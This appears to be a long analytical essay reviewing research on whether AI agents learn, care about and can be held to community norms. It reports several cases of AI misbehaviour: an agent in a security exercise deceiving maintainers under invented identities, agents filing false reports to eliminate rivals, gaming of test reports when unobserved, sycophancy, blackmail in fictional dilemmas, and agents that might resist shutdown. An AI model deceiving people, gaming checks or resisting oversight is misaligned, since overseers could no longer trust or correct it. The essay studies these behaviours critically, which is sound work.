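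When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, agents with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while agents without it often failed to settle on that fruit. When the villagers ignored the only chieftain, agents without the module kept obeying him despite repeated criticism. Agents with the module almost completely stopped obeying him when they had five villagers to learn from, but often still obeyed him when they had only one.

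The experiment was small, with three runs of each condition and at most five fruits to choose from. The villagers also made learning easy by explaining their criticism. One told an agent that she was disappointed by its "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance", which nearly states the norm. A newcomer has much less to learn from when people ignore a message or close a patch without comment.

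### A newcomer shut out of the conversation

Andrea Wynn and colleagues studied this harder case in *Reading the Room*. They set up a community of AI agents that discuss difficult exam questions and follow one arbitrary norm in all their messages. A newcomer isn't told what the norm is, and it gets the reply "No response" when it breaks the norm. Once it complies, it can read the others' answers and reasoning, which help it answer correctly.

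The researchers wrote 48 norms and tested them one at a time. Some were ordinary instructions about style, such as including a smiley, writing fewer than 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. Others used made-up words. A member might have to begin every message with "gramblix" or write "drendal" instead of "and". Because no real community has norms like these, an agent could not recall them from its training.

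The community had two established members, both running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The agents discussed 50 questions, each over several rounds. The newcomer only watched at first, then took part more and more often.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It hardly ever followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Replacing its model with Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic, did not solve the problem. The researchers then added four kinds of normative module, each of which edited the newcomer's draft before it went out.

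| Module | What it looked at | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Members' conversations | Rewrote the draft to match them |
| Infer + Edit | Members' conversations | Described the norm in words, then edited the draft to fit |
| Contrastive | Members' conversations and the newcomer's rejected messages | Looked for the difference, stated a rule and revised it after later discussions |
| Theory of Mind | Members' and the newcomer's messages | Estimated what each member believed the norm to be, then combined the estimates |

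All four modules helped, but none was reliable. Direct Edit, which doesn't produce a description of the norm, did best, and about 61% of its messages followed the norm. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the module's design. Across the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% and 6% of the time with the smaller models, because a wrong description of the norm spoiled every later message.

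Some of the failures had little to do with understanding the community. The modules were fairly good at adding a symbol or a fixed phrase (61%) but bad at norms that required an exact count (17%), which a model can break even when it knows the norm. The particular word also mattered, though a person would presumably find one as easy as another. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the same norm with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

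In a side test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, having the Theory of Mind module also estimate what each member thought the newcomer knew raised the success rate only slightly, from 20.0% to 21.1%. This fits the view of Leibo and colleagues that people can usually recognise a norm without working out what others believe about one another's beliefs, but a single run on six norms is weak evidence.

### Copying too much

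The researchers next gave individual members habits that the community did not enforce. For example, one member might always include a star, while another might keep using the word "side". The newcomer had to follow the norm but could ignore the habits without penalty.

The modules copied both the norm and the members' habits. The better a module was at following the norm, the more of the habits it copied, and several modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Even correct descriptions of the norm tended to include irrelevant behaviour. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, for example, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The modules had enough information to do better, since members could leave out another member's star and still get an answer, which would not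 have been possible if the community had required stars.

Psychologists call this over-imitation, and children do it too. In a typical experiment, an adult gets a reward by performing an unnecessary action and then a necessary one, such as tapping a box before opening it. Most children copy both. According to Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), when a puppet takes a turn and performs only the necessary action, children often tell it, without prompting, that it has made a mistake. They evidently think one is supposed to tap the box, not just that the adult happened to do so.

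Children are also selective about what they copy. Evans and colleagues (2018) showed children aged four to six several demonstrations, and varied how many demonstrators performed an unnecessary action. The children tended to follow the majority, but not when the majority did something unnecessary. Wynn and colleagues cite another experiment in which preschool children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant a material loss. But children may keep copying despite a considerable loss if an adult presents the unnecessary activity as the goal.

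Some over-imitation is sensible for a newcomer that is unsure of the rules. Adding a star to a message takes almost no effort, and leaving it out could mean exclusion, so a cautious newcomer should include one even if there is only a 10% chance that the community requires it. A fair test of judgement therefore has to give copying a significant downside.

Wynn and colleagues did this by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the members habits that took up a lot of space, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z. A newcomer that copied the sonnet habit would use roughly half of its words before reaching the question. Both the newcomer and its module were given the limit.

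A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, nearly all the combinations of module and model became much worse at both following the norm and answering the questions. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both measures fell by more than half. The falls were especially steep for the modules and models that had copied the most before. The researchers conclude from these falls that what had looked like learning a norm was indiscriminate imitation.

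### How much the result proves

In the experiment, these systems often failed to tell a norm from a habit. Wynn and colleagues also argue that modern language models have a gap that more scale or better prompting would not simply remove. Their evidence for this broader claim is weaker, partly because of how they instructed the models.

The newcomer with only a memory was instructed to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others stopped talking to it, but it was not told that the community had a hidden norm. Three of the four modules were given this information, and the instructions for two of them mentioned required symbols and "silly" conventions. So the modules may have helped mainly because they included the hint that there was a norm to look for. One could test this by giving the newcomer with only a memory the same hint in a single sentence.

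The instructions also explain some of the copying. Direct Edit had to make the draft consistent with the patterns in the members' conversations, which included their habits. Infer + Edit received only successful messages, so it could not compare them with rejected ones. Contrastive and Theory of Mind could make that comparison, so they are fairer tests of judgement. They copied fewer habits than Infer + Edit but still copied many. Contrastive was also at a disadvantage because its editing instructions banned special characters, and a third of the 48 norms required a symbol or an emoji.

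It is unclear how far the result extends to the most capable models. The newcomer's tiny size matters less than it might seem, because the module edited its messages before the others saw them. The models inside the modules matter more, and those with detailed results in the paper are far smaller than today's best models. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 nearly doubled the success rate on single norms, so a still larger model might do considerably better at those. Over-imitation is a harder problem, because in these tests it increased along with the ability to follow norms. Claude Sonnet's failure in the memory-only version shows that a strong model does not look for norms without prompting, at least in this setting, but such a model might succeed if prompted to.

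Artificial norms are harder to learn than real ones in one way, because an agent has less relevant knowledge to draw on. In a real software project, it can guess that tests are more likely to be required than stars, and this should help it ignore a maintainer's fondness for exclamation marks. But the task was also easier than in real life, because the invented community had only one norm, which its members never broke and always enforced. Real communities have hundreds of norms, which people follow inconsistently and enforce even less consistently.

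The silence after each breach is fairly realistic, because many online communities remove or ignore a message without explanation. Others give reasons, as matplotlib did when it closed MJ Rathbun's patch under its rule on human review. An agent given a reason faces an easier problem than the newcomer did.

The newcomer also could not plan its own experiments, because a fixed schedule determined when it watched and when it took part. If it could have chosen, it could have found out whether the star mattered by leaving it out once and seeing whether anyone replied. The researchers recommend building agents that ask whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a particular feature. Such tests are harmless in a simulation, but each one in a real project risks annoying a volunteer, so an agent should first look for past patches that lacked the feature and see whether the maintainers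 accepted them. If there are none, it can ask a maintainer, which takes up less of everyone's time than a series of deliberate mistakes.

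## Would an AI agent care what others think of it?

An agent that has learned what a project's maintainers dislike still needs a reason to avoid doing it. People usually have one because they want others to think well of them. Some writers argue that AI agents break norms they can state correctly because they lack this motive. Current agents often behave as if they wanted approval, especially from whoever they are talking to. There is much less evidence that they give weight to the opinions of people who can neither reward nor obstruct them.

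The columnist Rahul Matthan argues that AI agents don't care what others think of them. "There is nobody whose regard they seek," he writes in "Raising AI", which appeared in the Indian newspaper Mint in 2026. In July of that year, British government testers gave an agent a software-security exercise. The agent invented a person instead of looking for flaws in the code, and used that identity to try to persuade the maintainers of an open-source project to accept a malicious change. When a maintainer refused, the agent tried again under another name. Nobody had either instructed or forbidden it to deceive anyone. Matthan thinks people would have known better without being told, because they grow up among family, classmates and colleagues who judge them and whose good opinion they want.

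The incident fits this claim but doesn't prove it. Professional security testers also invent identities to trick people, with permission from the organisation they are testing, so the first false name might reflect a mistake about what the exercise allowed. The second false name is stronger evidence, because most people would feel embarrassed after such a refusal, whereas the agent dropped the name that had attracted suspicion and carried on. However, people who care a lot about their reputation also sometimes hide behind a new name.

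It is also unclear how much people's own compliance depends on wanting approval. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn norms, follow them and punish violations, and discusses whether the motive to follow them is psychologically basic. If it is, people follow norms partly as ends in themselves. Bicchieri's definition also allows for people who follow a norm just because they accept that others have a right to expect it. An agent might then take norms seriously without wanting anyone's approval.

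### How the wish for approval works

Steven Byrnes, who studies how human drives might inform the design of AI, has developed a more detailed version of the claim. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with an innate reward function. Pain counts as bad, eating when hungry counts as good, and dozens of other things count too. One of them is what he calls Approval Reward. It works roughly like this:

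1. Two people are paying attention to each other. In Byrnes's example, he is talking to a woman called Zoe. If Zoe seems to feel good, he feels good, and if she seems to feel bad, so does he. As a result, he wants her to like him and what he is doing.
2. The reward spreads to similar situations. Zoe may be somewhere else, but he imagines what she would think, and this also feels good or bad.
3. Because the thought is enough to trigger the reward, he can take pride in keeping a norm when nobody is watching.
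4. His wishes about himself change as well. He wants to have the kinds of desires that his friends and idols would admire if they could read his mind.

The contributor in the earlier example could gain 2 by skipping a project's tests and lying about it, with a 10% chance of losing 10, so on average she comes out ahead by 1. If she can't help picturing the maintainer's reaction, and this feels as bad as losing 3, then lying leaves her worse off by 2 on average. The discomfort doesn't depend on her chance of getting caught, so it would still deter her if that chance fell to zero.

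Byrnes explains some patience in the same way. He thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually enjoying it already, rather than putting up with something unpleasant for a later benefit, because she is proud of the plan and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them. He thinks Approval Reward probably fires thousands of times a day.

The drive makes people care more about some people's opinions than others'. Byrnes writes mostly of "friends and idols", and one of his examples is people who take a highly paid job in order to give the money to charity. Most people who heard of this plan used to assume it was an excuse for wanting the salary, but the plan has become more common now that a community admires it. Similarly, a human contributor who looked down on a project's maintainers might be proud of defying them. A human wish for approval would therefore not have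 been enough to make MJ Rathbun respect matplotlib's rules. The agent would also have had to admire matplotlib's maintainers, or at least someone who respected them.

Byrnes thinks the same drive leads people to shun and punish those who break norms. This is harder to explain, because criticising a cheat earns approval only if onlookers already take such criticism as a sign of good character. Some other motive would have to start the practice. Perhaps people naturally get angry at those who make their lives worse. Onlookers would then learn that anger shows what a person values, and people could win approval by getting angry at the right things.

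This account is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the drive to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified these groups. He also says he has not worked out all the details.

### Why rewarding a robot would not have the same effect

A developer might hope to teach an agent to value rules by rewarding it whenever it follows them. Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button each time he notices his robot obeying a rule. He thinks the robot would learn something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules" than to pride in obedience, and would deceive people if deception worked better.

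Suppose running a project's tests takes an agent 2 units of effort, and its developer gives it a reward of 5 after seeing that it has run them.

| What the agent does | Result if the developer is watching | Result if nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |
| Skips the tests | 0 | 0 |
| Skips them and fakes a report that fools the developer | 5 | 0 |

An agent that learns from these rewards will fake the report if it can. If it can't, it will run the tests only when the developer is watching. Watching in secret helps, because an agent that can't tell when it is being watched does better by running the tests as long as the chance of being seen is above 40%. But the agent's only reason to run them is still that someone might see, so it will skip them once it gets good enough at telling when nobody is watching.

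Byrnes traces the difference to what triggers the reward. He says a desire can affect someone in three ways: the person may act on it, other people may detect it, or the person's own reward function may detect it. In his theory, Approval Reward works in the third way. The contributor's brain responds to the thought of lying, so she feels bad before she does anything a maintainer could see. The robot's button responds only to what its developer notices.

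Developers have some access to an agent's thoughts, because many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This resembles the second of Byrnes's three routes, which he sets aside because it has its own problems. One likely problem is that an agent rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to write reasoning that only looks acceptable, just as the robot learned to be seen obeying.

### Which AI systems would have it

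According to Byrnes, whether a powerful AI would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how its developers build it. He considers three possibilities.

Language models learn largely by imitating people, who want approval, so the models behave to some extent as if they wanted it too. Optimists take this as a sign that alignment may be achievable. Pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to the most powerful kind of AI.

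However, most of the agents that communities now deal with are built on language models, so this case matters most to them. Imitation can also reproduce the less attractive side of caring what others think. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh and TomWikiAssist's complaint about the Wikipedia editors both read as if someone with hurt pride wrote them. People who want approval often write such things when they don't get it, and a model that has learned from their writing can do the same whether or not it wants anything.

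The second possibility is an AI that learns mainly from rewards. It would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers put one in, and nobody currently knows how. Nearly all reward functions researchers use respond to behaviour, as the robot's button does.

The third is an ideal utility maximiser, an agent that ranks outcomes and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Byrnes sees no way to give such an agent a human-like wish for approval. If it wants a bug fixed, it also wants to keep that goal, because losing it would make the fix less likely. It cares about a maintainer's disapproval only because that may help or hinder the fix.

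These possibilities overlap in today's agents, which developers first train on human writing and then reward for completing tasks. An agent might start with some of the human concern for reputation and lose part of it if the rewards don't depend on what others think of it.

An example Byrnes takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows what would be lost. If people are trying to help some creatures, and the creatures strongly dislike how they are doing it, most people would say the helpers should try something else. Byrnes thinks this seems obvious to humans because of Approval Reward. The agent MJ Rathbun, by contrast, attacked the maintainer when matplotlib turned down its help.

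An agent might still learn to accept a refusal for some other reason. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to do something dangerous. By that standard, an agent that never lies to maintainers is good enough, even if it doesn't care what they think of it. The essay concedes that this doesn't deal with every worry, since an AI that wants some distant result may find a way to reach it that its other principles don't rule out.

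### Trying to build the drive

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how to program such a drive. He imagines that researchers have built a powerful reinforcement learner modelled on the human brain. It lies and cheats whenever that benefits it, and the researchers ask him what reward function to give it instead.

Byrnes's proposal starts from two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about you in particular. Byrnes worries that sympathy alone would produce an AI that maximised people's pleasure regardless of what they wanted, for example by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI respect people's preferences and take pride in being honest and helpful. He would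 leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them.

To install these drives, developers would have to give the AI concepts of human emotions and label them so that the reward function could recognise them. They would also have to make sure that the AI used these concepts when it noticed or thought about a person, and that doing so triggered the reward. Byrnes suggests having the AI watch many videos of people, which might produce sympathy. It could also talk to people who react to its work, which might make it want their approval. Developers could choose whose approval counted by having software recognise particular people.

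The AI might care about the wrong beings. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Humans seem to have an innate ability to recognise one another by cues such as faces, ways of walking and the sound of speech, and Byrnes thinks that developers could build similar detectors with existing methods. An agent in an online community would need different detectors, because it usually encounters volunteers only as user names and text. Those communities also contain other agents that write like people, so it could not always tell from the text alone whether it was dealing with a person.

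Another worry is that the drive works in people only because they might get caught. Byrnes presents this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist says he imagines this because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it might even brainwash people into admiring it.

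The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. Byrnes then notes that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, he would worry more about the disagreement than the lie. He decides that his pride in being honest and correct matters more to him than what people think in the moment. He tentatively concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up in the right way.

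This is weak evidence, since it comes largely from one person's introspection. The pessimist's problem may also arise long before superintelligence. An agent that can fake a convincing test report, or return under a new name after someone turns it away, is already at less risk of shame than the humans it works with.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways someone can come to take pride in a trait. Suppose Bob becomes a proud wine expert. In the "person-first" route, he may do so because people he admires think highly of wine. In the "desire-first" route, he may already love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then be proud of resembling them.

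The person-first route has an obvious danger for an AI. If developers make the AI want the approval of someone called Hugh, all of its successes will involve Hugh expressing approval, but some may not involve honesty. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh reacts to the impression it makes.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. Developers would make the AI dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things, hoping that it would come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls such an AI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". This is his favourite plan, although he expects it to fail. He has also said he didn't mean to suggest Approval Reward would definitely solve alignment.

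Such an AI might be a valuable adviser but a tiresome member of a community. Byrnes notes that people don't generally think it kind to keep pressing a point when others would rather agree to disagree. For example, a maintainer who has rejected a patch doesn't want to debate the decision for a week, even with a contributor who is sincere and possibly right. So an agent designed this way would still have to learn when a community considers a discussion closed.

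### What would count as caring

An experiment can't easily show whether an agent feels anything when someone disapproves of it. It can show whether the agent gives weight to an opinion, meaning that it acts differently depending on what someone thinks. Three kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse:

| Kind of behaviour | Example at a software project |
|---|---|
| Acting as if it cares | The agent apologises when a maintainer objects, but does the same thing the next day |
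| Caring only about its user | It tries to please the user, and misleads the maintainer if this helps |
| Caring about third parties | It avoids wasting the maintainer's time even if the user would gain and nobody would find out |

A community needs the third kind from its members. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because an agent that is polite to everyone while people are watching could belong in any of the three rows.

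### Votes and complaints on Moltbook

The largest body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents vote on one another's posts and the votes add up to a popularity score called karma. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiled the activity of 148,335 agents during the site's first month.

To see whether agents respond to approval, the researchers found each agent's most popular post and calculated the share of that agent's posts that came after it. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and was steadily lower for agents with less karma, down to about 35%. The researchers conclude that agents post more after winning approval, and that the effect is stronger for popular agents.

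The figures don't establish this. An agent that posts once a day for 30 days, and happens to write its most popular post on day 12, makes 60% of its posts afterwards without changing its behaviour. And if a share above 50% means that approval encouraged the popular agents, the other agents' share of 35% should mean that approval discouraged them.

Of the 9,214 agents that the researchers could test, 71% also moved away from the interests described in their profiles after their most popular post. But agents drifted away from their profiles over time in any case. A craze for trading tokens, which accounted for 57% of all posts in the data, may also have contributed. An agent that joined the craze after its most popular post would appear to have abandoned its interests because of the votes.

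It is also unclear whether the agents or their human operators were responding. An upvote can affect what a language model writes only if it reaches the model, for example through a notification or its memory file. An operator who sees an agent become popular has a good reason to keep it running and ask for similar posts. Feng and colleagues cite research by Ning Li, which found that humans had started many of Moltbook's viral events.

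The token craze also led some agents to enforce a norm. On 9 February 2026 alone, agents published 356,389 posts in the format used for trading the tokens, 96% of that day's posts. Many appeared in communities unrelated to tokens. The researchers found 886 posts in such communities that discussed the flood in ordinary language, and 305 of them complained about it. One complaint was that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also came from 30 communities that the flood had not reached. Objecting to a breach that has not affected one's own community looks like a mild form of third-party punishment.

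It was very mild, however. There was about one such complaint for every 2,000 token posts, not counting any complaints in comments. Complaining also took almost no effort and carried no obvious risk. People often complain about spam in forums, so a model that continues familiar patterns of text would too. The study doesn't report whether the agents that posted the spam ever stopped because of the complaints. If they had stopped, that would have been better evidence that agents care what others think of them.

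When agents encountered hostility, they seldom responded with hostility. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral. Feng and colleagues describe this as disengaging from conflict. But about two-thirds of all posts on Moltbook received no comments, and replies to replies were very rare, so agents that ignored insults were mostly treating them like any other comment.

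### Regard for whoever is present

Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the person they are talking to. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because the model had become too flattering. Agents would have no reason to flatter if they were indifferent to everyone.

A possible explanation is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes a rater's approval work much like the reward button in Byrnes's robot example. Byrnes expects an AI that wants immediate approval to become sycophantic, and one that wants approval in the long run to try to brainwash people. Even an AI that was proud of being helpful might flatter its users if it had adopted the common view that contradicting people is unkind. Byrnes has his optimist reply that a sycophantic AI can still be useful for tasks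 whose results people can check. A user can check whether a patch works, but would find it much harder to check whether a maintainer was right to be offended.

Sycophancy can therefore weaken social norms when users ask about their own behaviour. Suppose a contributor has sent a maintainer six reminders in a week, and the maintainer has blocked him. He asks an AI model whether the maintainer overreacted. The project's other members would say he was in the wrong, but they aren't part of the conversation and don't rate the answer. If the model takes his side, it misinforms him about the norm, and he may break it again at another project.

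A researcher could test for this by describing the same dispute to a model twice, once from the contributor's point of view and once from the maintainer's. A model that applied the project's norms would reach the same verdict both times. If the project considers one person at fault but the model sides with each in turn, one of its answers contradicts the project's verdict. Both descriptions should contain the same facts, because otherwise the model could reach different verdicts just by accepting each account.

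Flattering someone is also different from caring about them. A friend of the contributor would probably tell him to stop sending reminders, or he will lose the goodwill of every maintainer he deals with. A sycophantic model puts his approval during the conversation ahead of what the maintainers will think of him later.

Agents on Moltbook show a similar pattern when they talk about someone who isn't there. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by humans, and defined gossip as talk that judges an absent third party. Gossip spreads reputations and helps groups enforce their norms, so a community that cares about reputation should produce a lot of it.

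The researchers used an AI model to classify 1,500 random posts from each site. Excluding gossip about human celebrities, they found gossip in 13.8% of the PTT posts and 2.3% of the Moltbook posts. The Moltbook figure rose to 5.3% when they also excluded automated token posts. About two-thirds of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and about a fifth was about their human operators.

The replies differed more clearly. Among gossip threads with at least one relevant reply, somebody challenged the judgement in 65.1% of the human threads but only 21.3% of the agent threads. Once someone had agreed with the original post, nobody went on to dissent in 83.6% of the agent threads, compared with 44.7% of the human ones. Moltbook's threads were shorter, but the gap remained when the researchers compared only the first few replies.

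The agent figures come from just 61 threads, and AI models did most of the labelling. When the researchers corrected for labelling errors, humans still challenged gossip between 1.5 and 3.6 times as often as agents did. The subjects of the gossip also differed, since humans gossiping about people they knew almost always discussed partners and exes, whereas agents criticised one another's work and often quoted logs or screenshots as evidence.

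Few agents are therefore likely to defend one that is the target of gossip. Its critics mostly agree with whoever spoke first, as a sycophantic assistant agrees with its user. Hua and colleagues can't say why. The agents might agree in order to bond with each other, as people sometimes do. They might each have judged the evidence independently and reached the same view. Or they might agree merely because agreement is a likely continuation of the conversation. Only the first explanation, bonding, involves caring what the other agents think.

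### Regard for everyone else

Some of the clearest evidence about third parties comes from experiments in which a user's interests conflict with other people's. In Taraz and colleagues' simulated company, many agents protected Alice's secret by misleading her colleagues. These agents gave more weight to what Alice wanted than to her colleagues' interest in hearing the truth. But Alice was hiding harassment, and many considerate people would mislead a colleague to protect her. The agent in the British security exercise had no such justification, although it is only one case.

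Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated one model's blackmail in fictional dilemmas by training it to give good ethical advice, without adding anything like Approval Reward. This counts against the view that an agent must want approval to treat people decently. But it doesn't show that the model cares what anyone thinks of it, because a model could refuse to blackmail people on principle and still ignore their opinions about everything else.

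To test whether an agent gives weight to third parties, a researcher could send it to two simulated projects that are identical except that the maintainers of the first welcome reminders and those of the second find them a burden. Neither group can trace the reminders to the agent or its user. The agent learns this from repeated experience, because stating it in the instructions might suggest that the scenario is about cheating. If the agent sends fewer reminders to the second project, even though more would help its user, it is giving weight to the maintainers.

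The agent might still be responding only to the burden on the maintainers' time. The researcher could check by replacing the reminders with something that the second group happens to dislike but that harms no one, such as a patch title that doesn't name the part of the program being changed. If the agent followed the group's rule for titles even when nobody could ever trace the patch to the agent or its user, it would be giving weight to the maintainers' disapproval itself, or to the rule for its own sake.

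## Can punishment and reputation restrain an agent that does not care?

A community may not need an agent to care about disapproval if it can stop the agent from gaining by breaking a norm. Groups have always had members who follow the rules only because they would lose too much by breaking them. But penalties and bad reputations work on people partly because people can't easily change their identity or forget what happened to them, and AI agents often can. In experiments so far, groups of agents have used reputation fairly successfully to decide which agents to exclude. There is much less evidence that a penalty improves the behaviour of the agent that receives it.

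### What a sanction needs

Suppose maintainers catch a contributor lying about a project's tests and block her account. The block improves her behaviour only under four conditions. She must have a lasting identity, so she can't come back the next day as a stranger. She and the maintainers must remember what happened. She must lose something she wants, such as the chance to contribute. The loss must change what she does next.

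Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, give a longer list of conditions for reputation to keep people honest. For example, past behaviour has to predict future behaviour, bystanders have to learn from what happens to offenders, and third parties have to know how someone has behaved. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that people will keep helping strangers for the sake of their own reputation only if the chance of knowing a stranger's record is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If reviewing a stranger's patch takes one hour and saves the stranger four, contributors need to know the stranger's record more than a quarter of the time.

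New identities must also be hard to obtain. In the earlier example, an agent gained 2 by skipping the tests and lost 10 if the maintainers caught it, so a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter it. If a caught agent can open a new account and lose only 1, it gains by skipping the tests even if the maintainers catch it every time. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that where members can change names without any loss, a community can do no better than to make every newcomer earn its trust, which penalises honest newcomers for what dishonest ones do.

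None of these conditions requires the agent to want approval. An agent that only wants to get a bug fixed still loses something when a project blocks it, because it can no longer submit the fix.

### Fines, prison and shame

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks whether the methods that law and economics use to control human agents, such as employees and company directors, would work on AI agents. When a human agent misbehaves, the principal can dismiss them, courts can fine or imprison them, and other people can shun them. Fines deter people who want money, prison deters people who value their freedom, and stigma deters people who care what others think. By default, AI agents don't value money, freedom or the opinions of others. As the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it, robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

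A developer could try to give an agent something to lose, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent with its own money would have a reason to put its interests ahead of its principal's, which is the conflict that the law of agency tries to prevent. For instance, if a project fined the agent for each bad patch, the agent might hide its failures from its user. An agent that valued its freedom might fear confinement, but it would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

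A deposit avoids some of these problems. Suppose a project asks an agent's operator to put down $100 and keeps the money if it has to block the agent. Each new identity then requires another $100, and the agent needs no money of its own. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could work in principle, but point out that they control agents through economic regulation rather than reputation. Deposits would also keep out people who can't afford them, a serious drawback for a volunteer project.

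Kolt also argues that penalties often address the wrong problem. A company director who harms shareholders may be disloyal, but a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation is usually just incompetent. Similarly, the newcomers that opened their short messages with a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't work out why the community was punishing them with silence, so a heavier penalty would not have helped.

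### Agents with replaceable parts

An agent consists of a language model, instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them. Its operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name. Hu and colleagues therefore compare an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has several distinct personalities in one body. Courts have never settled which personality should be held responsible for what another did.

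A reputation attaches to an agent's name, so an operator can separate it from the behaviour that earned it. An operator might build a good record with a careful model, then switch to a careless one under the same account. If an agent has a bad record, its operator can start an identical one under a new name. Someone else can copy a trusted agent's behaviour, alter the copy and benefit from the resemblance. Agents also work fast enough to build a record of thousands of small, honest transactions within hours, then use it to cheat in a single large one.

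An agent's memory is just as easy to change. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which somebody writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may generate apologies and promises to reform, but because a model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, the lesson disappears when the context is cleared. Outsiders can also plant false memories, and one attack they cite succeeded 98.2% of the time. In a survey of 3,559 people that they discuss, respondents wanted to punish AI systems for wrongdoing while recognising that punishment would not deter the systems.

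Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot work on language-model agents because of how they are built, and that communities should constrain and monitor agents in advance instead. The first conclusion is too strong, because a lesson kept in an agent's memory file can influence the agent without changing the model's parameters. They also accept that one reputation system for simulated agents works, because those agents keep stable identities and configurations. So the main problem is that operators can change an agent's identity or configuration without anyone noticing. Certificates and registries for agents are attempts to limit this.

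### Agents that report one another

A reputation can also help a group decide whom to believe, which doesn't depend on the agent's feelings at all. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this use of reputation with agents that could report one another for breaking rules. An agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the run. The researchers built three environments:

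| Environment | What the agents compete for | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Votes from 64 simulated users for posts that advertise a product | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbot services | The preference of five simulated users when two agents answer the same request | OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use |
| Fishery | Fish from a shared lake, whose stock can collapse | A United Nations code of conduct for fisheries |

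Each run lasted 15 rounds, and half of the agents were bad. The researchers trained some of the bad agents on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code, and instructed others to win at all costs. Some versions of this instruction included a hint or an explicit order to misuse the reports.

At first, any report led to the reported agent's immediate removal. Bad agents broke the rules more often than good ones and also filed false reports against competitors. The agents trained on harmful material did this without being trained or told to, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a rival. In the marketing and chatbot environments, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

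In the fishery, the same agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign of strategy, since a marketer gains from removing any rival, while a fishing agent gains most from removing one that overfishes. Agents told to win at all costs were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishery's agents within three rounds.

The researchers then tried four improvements. In the simplest, a small language model checked each report before the system removed anyone. This reduced the damage, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round without penalty. A second version removed anyone whose report failed the check, which punished an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

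The other two versions gave each agent a reputation as a reporter. If v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed, its reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the system checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a known liar needs others to support its accusation.

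This formula lets an agent keep a respectable reputation indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones. The final version replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k is a penalty factor, so each false report counts for more than a true one and more than the false report before it. If k is 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

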